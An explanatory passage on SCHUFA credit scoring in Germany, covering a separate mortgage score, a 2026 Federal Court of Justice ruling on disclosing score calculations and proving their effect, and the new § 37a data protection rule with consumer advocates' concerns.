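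SCHUFA has a separate score for mortgages alongside the published one, according to an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that Hesse summarises. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), companies can also request additional credit data, and SCHUFA rejects the charge that it is less transparent than it claims. If a bank refuses the woman in the example because of her mortgage score, her 840 points will help her as little as the good score helped CK.

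On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside judgments by a regional appeal court in Dresden, which had held that SCHUFA must disclose how it weighted the criteria in its older scores. The federal court sent four cases back to Dresden (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). Hubrig (2026) explains in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* that people can generally demand a fuller account of the calculation only once a score has noticeably affected a contract.

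The federal court also made that effect easier to prove. If SCHUFA sends a company a score and the company refuses the customer soon afterwards, courts will presume that the score was the reason, and the customer no longer needs the company's internal records. Hubrig welcomes this but objects that people now get the right to an explanation only after the damage is done. A person could not use it to find a fault in the process before applying for a flat. But the EU ruling also concerned someone a company had already turned away, and the right it interprets applies to automated decisions, not to every calculation. The restriction matters little for the new score, which anyone can look up, but it could keep people from learning about the older and additional scores in advance.

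A new section of Germany's data protection act, § 37a, has governed credit scoring since 20 November 2026. Schaaf reports that SCHUFA must now disclose what influences its score most. A list of the strongest influences and their sizes almost fully explains a score that is a sum of points, but it could leave out how the criteria combine in a model where they interact. In June, vzbv expected the section to strengthen consumers' rights but asked whether it would reliably cover every score that companies obtain from outside, and how customers would find out whether a score had led to their being refused a loan or a phone contract.
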